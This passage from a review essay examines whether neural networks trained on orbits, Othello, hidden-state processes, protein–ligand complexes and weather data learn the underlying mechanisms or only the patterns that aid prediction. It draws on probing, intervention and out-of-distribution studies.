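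Vafa and colleagues avoided linear probes because these can't show which of several readable descriptions a network uses. Liu and colleagues' results illustrate this problem, because both of their networks scored about 0.9 or better on force and on ellipses.

Force is also unusually easy to find, because the formula for the next position can be turned around:

acceleration = (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt²

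In the example, the horizontal part is (0.9801 − 2 + 0.9801)/0.04, or about −1. If a linear probe can read all three positions accurately from a layer, it can also read the force, even if the network found the next position by continuing an ellipse. So the score of 0.999 might partly reflect accurate prediction rather than a calculation of force. A network with a context of 100 has less need to keep the previous position in a readable form, which might be one reason it scored lower.

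Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that a probe can read a quantity from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use it. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and found that a linear probe could read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly. They then replaced the energy reading in the network's activations with the value from a different state. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01, so the network was not using this reading. For a body moving under an inverse-square force, the probe's R² for energy was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02.

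When Liao and Cao trained a new output to report a quantity that depends on the pendulum's energy, the same overwriting had a strong effect, with a correlation of 0.97. This is not very surprising, since the network needed the energy to compute the new output. More usefully, they compared networks from which a probe could read the right quantity perfectly, and found that the effect of overwriting it predicted how well each network would do outside its training range. The probe scores could not predict this because they were all the same.

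These experiments don't show that Liu and colleagues' networks ignore force. A network can calculate the next step without the energy, but it needs the force if it uses Newton's method. Also, Liao and Cao changed only one direction in the activations, so the network may have used other copies of the energy.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to change the network's internal representation of the force. In the example orbit, halving the represented force should have the same effect as halving the star's mass, moving the predicted horizontal position from 0.9799 to 0.9999. Researchers could also change the ellipse parameters represented in a network with a long context and see whether its forecast follows the altered ellipse.

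They would have to make the change in a layer where the next position is not yet readable, because in later layers changing the force reading may simply change the predicted position along with it. Liao and Cao warn about a similar effect with quantities that are linear functions of the output.

The researchers should also change the orbits, for instance by adding collisions or using stars of different masses. Changing the star's mass would not be a fair test of Liu and colleagues' networks, which were trained only on orbits with GM = 1 and so could not learn that this value varies between stars. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026), which studies networks that predict motion under gravity, points out that low error at the strengths of gravity used in training does not by itself limit the error at a new strength. A fair test would need training data that includes stars of several masses, with other masses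 held back for testing.

A wrong forecast after such a change would still be ambiguous, because the network may have learned the right law but applied it to the wrong starting state. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) makes this point about networks that generate video. Researchers would therefore need to check separately that the network has the planet's position and velocity right.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this programme in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers much like the one Vafa and colleagues used, with about the same number of parameters and 7,000 bins. In some versions, they also trained the network to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant during an orbit. This improved its forecasts of positions, even though the network doesn't use the estimate to make them. But across their experiments,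 which also included pendulums and springs, more accurate estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better long forecasts.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on 25 force values per orbit, then tested them on more elongated orbits and different star masses without further training. This test is closer to how Newton's ideas were confirmed, on cases that had not been used to develop them. In some comparisons, the networks predicted the direction of the force better if their earlier training had linked each planet's representation at one moment to its representation at the next.

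## Is the mechanism tracked, or only what helps prediction? Evidence from games and hidden-state processes

In the orbit experiments, the training data included each planet's position, and three successive positions are enough to work out the force. A network that learns a board game from lists of moves is not given the board positions. If its internal states match the board anyway, it has recovered something its data did not show.

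### A network that never saw the board

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line. The trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, its present colour depends on much of the game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as C4 or C5, and the network was not told that these two squares are neighbours. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained another network without any games that opened with C5, and it still made illegal predictions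 only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Such a probe might compute the board state itself, but its error on the random network was still about 25 per cent, so the low error depended mostly on what the network had learned in training.

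To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They counted as mistakes any of the network's top moves that were illegal on the altered board and any legal moves missing from them. Altering the activations reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. They repeated the test with boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game had led to such a board, so the network could hardly have been looking up familiar positions.

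Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. They could also change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10.

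This is a milder version of Boge's worry about features that nobody has a concept for. Both teams knew the rules of Othello, but only the second found the labels under which the network's encoding is simple.

The network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and in some positions no layer had the whole board right. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them without working out the whole board. Altering the represented board in late positions still changed the network's moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 mistakes. The researchers suspect that the network uses the board and a simpler method side by side.

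*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) objects that separate probes for the 64 squares cannot measure whether the squares fit together as a board. It retests the hypothesis without relying on probes, using several language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reports more direct support for it.

### New tasks on the same board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe, the fine-tuning test from the orbit experiments, to Othello and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained their own networks on 20 million games. According to the main text, every network's top prediction was legal about 90 per cent of the time, but the detailed results give 99.9 per cent for the transformer.

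This time, each new task was to learn a random label, 0 or 1, for every board. Two lists of the same moves in different orders can lead to the same board, so a fine-tuned copy that generalises from the board should give both lists the same label. Its labels for different boards should be unrelated. On both scores below, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network would score.

| Network | Same label for the same board | Unrelated labels for different boards |
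|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Simple recurrent network, no earlier training | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| Simple recurrent network, trained on Othello | 0.632 | 0.797 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer give the same label to the same board more often on new tasks. It did have this effect on the recurrent network and the three other designs tested.

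Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. The copies in the labelling test also tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling different boards apart was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed.

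The scores for different boards are hard to interpret. A network that encodes the board square by square would represent two boards similarly if they differ by one disc, but under the random labels they are as unrelated as any other pair. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common. This objection doesn't apply to the score of 0.703, since a copy that relied only on the board would have scored 1. But the test used only the first ten moves, and all its openings were reorderings of one another.

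The same paper also has evidence on the other side. When the new task was to say whether black or white had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was 95.6 per cent accurate and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. Training on Othello also helped with tasks about the top half of the board and its edges. That is hard to explain unless the network already had much of the board in a usable form. Most likely, the network encodes the board and uses it to choose moves, but doesn't automatically rely on it when learning something new from a few examples.

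### Five positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues also tried a much simpler world, a line of two to five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The agent cannot move left from the first position or right from the last.

With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal. With earlier training, the transformer's score for treating equal positions alike rose from 0.268 to 0.483, but its score for telling positions apart fell from 0.742 to 0.677. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, did much better on both measures, scoring 0.782 and 0.921. Scores generally fell as the line got longer.

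Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three tokens next, and the networks tended to confuse them. But the positions differ in which longer sequences of moves are legal. From position 4, a single step right makes another step right illegal, whereas from position 2 it takes three steps. A network that always predicts legal tokens has to count these steps somehow. It may represent the position at some stage of its calculation and lose it before the output, which only needs to reflect whether the agent is at one of the ends.

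### Working out a hidden state

Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, describes exactly which distinctions a predictor has to keep. It deals with hidden Markov models, machines whose hidden states produce visible symbols.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states. In state A it emits a 1 with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.2. Otherwise it emits a 0. After each symbol, it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer who knows all this, but not the machine's current state, starts with even odds and sees a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine was in state A is

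0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818

The machine may then have switched, so the probability that it is in state A for the next symbol is

0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.755

A belief state is the set of probabilities that an observer should assign to the hidden states. The table shows how the belief state depends on the symbols observed so far.

| Symbols seen | Probability of state A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
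|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| 0 | 0.189 | 0.332 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.322 | 0.425 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.509 | 0.557 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order, so counting the 1s isn't enough. To predict as well as possible, a network has to do something equivalent to this calculation, although it is given neither the states nor the probabilities.

### Belief states inside transformers

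Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers. One of their machines, Mess3, has three hidden states, so its belief states can be drawn as points in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

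The researchers trained a transformer to predict Mess3's next symbol and recorded 64 activations from its last layer after each sequence. A linear map from these activations to the correct probabilities reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on sequences they had not used to fit it. When they paired the sequences with the wrong belief states, the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

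With Mess3, belief states that are far apart also predict different next symbols, so the fractal might reflect only those predictions. In a second machine, different belief states can predict the same next symbol. The machine emits two random bits, then a third symbol that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and an observer who knows that the second comes next both give a 1 even odds, but only the second observer will be able to predict the following symbol once the next one appears. The distances between the transformer's internal states matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, and the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

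The researchers could recover this machine's belief states only by combining all the layers, because distinctions that no longer matter for predicting the next symbol can disappear before the output. This may partly explain the results for Othello and the line. When a network is adapted to a new task, its output normally comes from the last layer, which may already represent two positions similarly if they allow the same next moves.

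These transformers meet the requirement that a network carry information about the hidden state. Shai and colleagues did not test directly whether the networks update belief states as Bayes' rule prescribes, and their machines had at most five hidden states. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the network's own mechanism. A transformer processes the earlier symbols in parallel instead of updating after each one. When the equations for optimal prediction are adjusted to allow for this, they predict in detail how the network weights earlier symbols and what shapes its activations form. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the Mess3 experiment to a range of network sizes.

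Real data usually come from many processes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single token, one of 432, and trained a transformer on the resulting sequences. Each process had three dimensions. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. It took 11 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's activations, and the processes were represented in nearly separate sets of directions.

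The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, uncertainty about one process becomes linked to uncertainty about the others, and tracking each process separately loses information. The transformer still started with about 10 dimensions and expanded later only if there was enough noise. So predictive accuracy alone doesn't determine what a network represents. This transformer also had an inductive bias towards independent parts, which helps it match a world made of such parts but could mislead it if the parts interact.

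All these experiments require knowing the correct belief states in advance. Nobody can calculate them for natural language, and there would be too many to fit into a network without compression. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for the shapes that belief states would form, using sparse autoencoders to split a network's activity into separate features.

### Two machines that emit the same data

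Even a perfect predictor may not recover the machine that generated its data, because different machines can produce the same distribution of sequences. Suppose one machine has a single state and emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. Another has two states, A and B. It always emits 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and after every symbol it moves to A or B with equal probability.

Both machines produce every sequence of n symbols with probability ½ⁿ, so no one could tell them apart from any amount of output. Yet the second machine has a hidden state that completely determines each symbol. If someone held it in state A, it would emit 1s forever. This intervention isn't possible on the first machine, which has no state A.

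A network trained on these sequences cannot learn anything about A and B from them, because the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.5 whatever came before. At most, training can lead it to group together histories that give the same probabilities for every future, which for the fair coin puts all histories in one group. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden machines can generate any given process, and they expect transformers to learn belief states for a minimal one. Those belief states summarize what the past implies about the future, but the machine that actually generated the data may have more parts than the minimal one.

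In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences that no machine with finitely many hidden states can generate. A single qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can generate them. In both kinds of network, the activations mapped linearly onto the qubit's states. But an ordinary computer could produce the same sequences by calculating the qubit's state with decimal numbers. The activations would be the same in either case, so they are not evidence that a quantum process generated the data.

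Othello is an unusually favourable case because the board and the player to move determine which moves can follow, so a good summary of the possible futures will contain most of the board. Shai and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on games encode the board. Predicting medical records may not require encoding the diseases and decisions behind them, since many different ones could lead to the same sequence of entries.

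### Whether networks converge on one picture of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become larger and more capable, they end up with the same internal states, even when trained on very different data. If so, that might be a sign that they have found something real. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

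Huh and colleagues compared an image network with a language model using photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others that the image network placed closest to it, and the ten captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to those photographs, the pair scores 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores, even though they had trained only on text. Among 78 image networks, those that solved more tasks were also more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so capable networks have less room to differ.

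*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how much agreement there is, because the original comparison used only 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, so the two networks can agree simply because there is nothing closer. With millions of pairs, the nearest neighbour might be a car at the same angle for the image network and a car of the same make for the language model. The average score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but image networks still agreed closely with one another as the collection grew. The researchers conclude that images and text share broad categories but not finer structure. They also found that the improvement with better language models levels off.

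Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on similarity even if they have nothing in common. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores arise by chance. The trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared, though networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when applied to the best score among many layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

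*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. Huh and colleagues say the networks converge to a representation of the joint distribution of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the distribution is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. A bigger difficulty for learning about mechanisms is that, even if the convergence is real, networks could agree perfectly about the distribution without having found the mechanism that produced it. In the barometer example, three different mechanisms produced the same distribution of needles and storms.

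Agreement between an image network and a text network is still better evidence than agreement between two image networks, because a quirk of cameras is unlikely to also affect captions. But people choose both what to photograph and how to describe it, so two networks may agree because they have picked up the same human habits. Landau and Keren argue that we cannot tell from convergence alone what the shared states are about, and that a stronger hypothesis would require examining what networks do with those states in particular tasks.

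### Cases where prediction and mechanism come apart

To tell whether a network tracks a mechanism or only what helps prediction, researchers need to look at parts of the mechanism that no longer affect the data. Near the end of an Othello game, for instance, a corner may be the only empty square. Whether a player can move there depends only on the 21 discs in its row, column and diagonal. The other 42 discs help decide who wins, but they cannot affect any further move. If probes read those 42 as accurately as the 21, the network is tracking more of the board than prediction requires, perhaps because one general method is easier to learn than a separate one for late positions. If probes read the 42 much less accurately, the network is tracking mainly what helps prediction.

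With hidden-state machines, researchers could test whether a network uses its belief state by overwriting it. If it does, then in the two-state example, changing the represented probability of state A from 0.755 to 0.189 should lower the predicted chance of a 1 from 0.728 to 0.332, and later predictions should follow the same update rule. To distinguish machines that emit identical data, the network would also need records of what happens when someone jams them.

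Researchers could test the Platonic hypothesis in a similar way. They could simulate scenes in which they know the position and weight of every object, then train one network on pictures of the scenes and another on written descriptions. They could then check whether the states the two networks share match the objects or only broad categories of scene. They could also make an object heavier in the simulation and see whether both networks predict what happens next.

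## Do accurate scientific models respond to change as the mechanism would? Evidence from proteins and weather

Drug designers and weather services already use neural networks. Nobody knows the mechanisms behind proteins and weather as completely as the rules of Othello, but physicists know a lot about the forces between atoms and the motion of air. Researchers can therefore change a network's input in a way whose effect physics predicts, and check whether its output changes to match.

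### What evolutionary records reveal about a protein's shape

AlphaFold 2 relies on co-evolutionary signals and, when available, on templates (the known structures of similar proteins), as *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* explains. It does not simulate the forces that fold a protein's chain of amino acids.

Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 10 touches a negatively charged one at position 50, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 10 negative, the protein may stop working unless position 50 becomes positive. The protein's surviving relatives will therefore tend to have opposite charges at these positions. A network trained on the sequences of many related proteins can detect that the amino acids at the two positions change together, and infer that the positions are close, without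 any information about charge. With enough such pairs, it can work out the protein's shape.

The evolutionary record reflects physics because organisms whose proteins folded badly tended to die out. But the record is an effect of the protein's shape, as a barometer reading is an effect of air pressure.

In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned some of the physics of protein structure. A protein settles into a low-energy shape, so predicting its structure requires a way to score shapes and a way to search through an enormous number of them. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that the network scores shapes with a learned, approximate energy function and needs the sequences of related proteins mainly for the search. To test this, they withheld those sequences and gave the network candidate shapes of varying quality. Its confidence scores ranked the candidates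 by quality very accurately.

That is good evidence that the network can recognise a correct structure without the record, but weaker evidence that it has learned an energy function, because a score based on resemblance to known structures might produce a similar ranking. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites other studies that reached the opposite conclusion, including one that found that predictions for proteins that switch between two shapes relied on memorised structures. A real energy function should also give the right answer when someone changes the atoms.

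### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters and colleagues ran such a test on co-folding networks, which predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, such as a drug. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method.

Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place. The researchers tested three ways of replacing all 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repellent, to fill the binding site. The third replaced each amino acid with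 one of very different size and polarity.

They also altered the small molecules. They replaced ATP's phosphates with positively charged groups and added methyl groups to glucose. The methyl groups take up space and prevent glucose from forming hydrogen bonds with its protein. They then used physics-based simulations to estimate how likely each molecule was to be in its binding site. The four networks were AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

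| Change | Simulated probability of binding | What the networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ATP and CDK2, no change | 0.61 | All four put ATP in the right place |
| Glycine in the binding site | 0.42 | All four left ATP there |
| Phenylalanine in the binding site | 0.00 | Two left ATP fully inside, and the other two still favoured the site |
| Dissimilar amino acids in the binding site | 0.00 | ATP stayed in the site |
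| Positive groups instead of phosphates | 0.00 | At the highest charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the molecule, and the other two hardly did |
| Glucose, no change | 0.91 | All four found the site |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 | Chai-1 moved it out, and the others hardly reacted |
| Glucose with three or more methyl groups | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually moved it out, Chai-1 kept it out, and Boltz-1 left it close to the site |

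The phenylalanine result is the strongest evidence of failure, because there was no room for ATP and some predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The glycine result is much weaker evidence, since the simulation also had ATP in the site 42 per cent of the time. Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 responded correctly to the first methyl group, but according to their simulation, glucose should usually still have been bound. Chai-1 seems to react too strongly to methyl groups and too weakly to charge.

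The networks had trained on the CDK2 structure and might have memorised it, so the researchers repeated the mutations on another protein, MEK1, whose complex with a drug-like molecule was not in the training data. Three networks predicted almost the same position for the molecule after every mutation, and the fourth had failed even on the original protein. The researchers also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Where its confidence was high, it placed the molecule correctly in 78 per cent of the original proteins and in the same place in 42 to 52 per cent of the mutated ones. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the mutations in many cases, but often fails to.

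Masters and colleagues suggest that the networks' inputs partly explain this. A database search for related proteins and templates will probably return the same results for the mutated protein as for the original, so much of the input stays the same. But the networks also receive the mutated sequence and could have given it more weight.

The networks could at least have reported low confidence, even if the test is unfair because they learn from complexes that exist and have to put the molecule somewhere. But *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) notes that mutations that reversed the charges around ATP did not substantially reduce their confidence. It also notes that predictions get worse for longer proteins, although the physics is the same. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a benchmark of current networks, accuracy depended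 strongly on how similar a complex was to the training data.

### Forecasting without equations

Conventional weather simulations solve their equations in many short steps. The German model ICON, for example, uses 36-second steps when its grid points are about 20 kilometres apart. These simulations use approximate rules for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. Learned forecasters, including the networks in Beisbart's weather example, use none of these equations. Pangu-Weather takes in the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure around the globe and outputs the same quantities 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours later. For a longer forecast, it uses its own output as the next input. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

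Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran Pangu-Weather on conditions unlike its training data. They started with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any single day, and added a disturbance in one place. The effects spread outwards much as they do in the real atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam had expected the weather to change everywhere at once, because nothing in the training had ruled that out.

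In the hardest test, they created an area of low pressure several kilometres above the North Pacific without changing the wind. In reality, air starts to flow towards low pressure, and the earth's rotation then turns it until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather, the added wind blew towards the low at about 5 metres per second after one hour. After three hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning, and after six hours it blew almost entirely around the low. The timing is plausible, since the earth's rotation takes about nine hours to turn the direction of a pendulum's swing by 90 degrees at that latitude. Air this far out of balance is rare outside the tropics, so the network is unlikely to have copied the response from a similar case.

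Hakim and Masanam also added low-pressure areas to the summer Atlantic. The weakest ones did not grow, but those more than about 5 hectopascals deep became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a low that had grown into a hurricane died out. This is physically correct because hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour. It is weaker evidence than the wind test, though, because the training data contain no hurricanes in dry air, so a model that had only learned that correlation could give the same result. The researchers compared all these results with theory and earlier studies, but did not repeat the experiments in a physics-based model.

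### Missing butterflies

Pangu-Weather did much worse when Selz and Craig (2023) tested it with very small disturbances in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Two forecasts that start from slightly different measurements drift apart. With measurement errors as large as today's, the energy of the difference between their winds doubles about once a day. Making the initial error 1,000 times smaller would make this energy a million times smaller at the start. If smaller errors grew at the same rate, forecasts would stay accurate for about 20 more days, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and another 1,000-fold reduction would add another 20.

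The real atmosphere has a butterfly effect in the strict sense. Tiny errors grow extremely fast in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales, so even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

Selz and Craig ran both Pangu-Weather and ICON with initial-condition errors of today's size and with errors 1,000 times smaller. The larger errors grew in much the same way in both models. With the smaller errors, the energy of the difference between runs only tripled over three days in Pangu-Weather and ended up about 100,000 times lower than in ICON.

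In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) then tested six learned or partly learned models for six signs of the effect. None reproduced it in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it was numerical noise, spread evenly over the map instead of concentrated where it was raining. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor. Someone who measured only the speed of growth could have mistaken this noise for the butterfly effect.

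Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks of the same design on different parts of the data. A network trained only on the slow variables, recorded at long intervals, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. One trained on all the data showed something close to the effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

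The researchers found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but it showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, tiny errors grew quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. But short steps alone don't produce the butterfly effect, because in the toy atmosphere the networks trained only on slow variables lacked it even with very short steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real effect, partly because its errors did not always grow fastest where it was raining.

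They also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing nearly erase differences that the calculation would have to restore from tiny traces. The network therefore learned dynamics that are much more reversible than the atmosphere's.

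Their explanation is that a network can learn how clouds and gusts affect large weather systems on average without reproducing the errors that grow in those clouds and gusts. If so, the networks forecast well partly because they leave out some of the mechanism. Similarly, the orbit network with the longer context forecast better but encoded the force less precisely.

### Storms stronger than any in training

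Extreme weather tests whether a network can apply what it has learned beyond the range of its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the network FourCastNet with and without strong tropical cyclones. For one version, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure falls below about 970 hectopascals.

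This version predicted ordinary weather as well as the others did, so the usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. But its predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A version that had lost the same number of samples at random did fairly well, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

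The training data still included storms from outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hectopascals. These did not help, probably because temperature contrasts drive them instead of condensing vapour. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, however, FourCastNet could often predict Category 5 storms there using what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. It could not transfer what it had learned from weak tropical cyclones to strong ones, although the same process drives both. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines transfer between regions in the case of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

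Forecasts of real weather records show a similar limit. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2020 in which a place was hotter, colder or windier than in any year of the training data. They found 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid point and time separately. Two learned models, GraphCast and Fuxi, predicted temperature better overall than the leading European physics-based model, but the physics-based model beat every learned model on the records at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as would happen if their forecasts stayed close to the old extremes.

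Newer networks forecast cyclones much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a database of historical storms. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) also reports gains over a physics-based system in a study of 178 cyclones, though the networks' storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5. Neither study repeated Sun and colleagues' test, which removed strong storms from the training data.

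### Strengthening a hurricane from inside the network

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used a sparse autoencoder to split GraphCast's activations into 4,096 features and found one that was active mainly at tropical cyclones. They then strengthened or weakened this feature at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening it gave the predicted storm faster winds and lower pressure but left its path roughly the same.

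A physically realistic hurricane has to keep wind and pressure in balance:

inward pressure force = V²/r + fV

V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre and f depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the centre, with f at 0.00007 per second, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a pressure force of 0.0535 newtons per kilogram of air. A wind of 60 metres per second requires 0.0762, so a 20 per cent increase in wind speed requires about 42 per cent more force. GraphCast's storms stayed close to this balance when the researchers made moderate changes to the feature. When they increased the feature by 50 per cent, the storm became unphysical.

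They note that the balance might not come from the feature, because later layers may correct whatever an intervention disturbs. Even then, some part of the network would have to relate wind to pressure. Sun and colleagues tested FourCastNet for the same balance. Its forecasts of Category 5 storms violated the balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the training data included strong storms. The GraphCast result may therefore not hold for other networks or for the strongest storms.

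The network's representation of a cyclone is also spread across several features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, split the activations of one GraphCast layer in five ways and compared the features with 205 cyclones. Each time, several features carried information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure pattern. In deeper layers, the feature that best matched the storm's position fitted its position six hours later better than its current one, which suggests that the forecast takes shape gradually. These results are only correlations, because the researchers did not intervene on the features.

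### Tracking by degrees

The weather networks respond to change more realistically than the co-folding networks do, and the training data may explain much of the difference. Weather data show how disturbances develop from many different starting points, whereas protein structures show only the end result and contain little information about molecules that fail to bind. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because Hakim and Masanam looked for broadly realistic behaviour, while Masters and colleagues chose changes meant to make binding impossible.

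The answer is mixed for both groups of networks. Pangu-Weather, for example, responds correctly to a sudden drop in pressure but wrongly to a tiny error. Physics-based models also vary in how closely they follow the atmosphere. In Selz and Craig's first study, ICON on a 20-kilometre grid underestimated the effect of tiny errors by a factor of about 4 compared with ICON on a 2.5-kilometre grid, although both solve equations for the motion of air.

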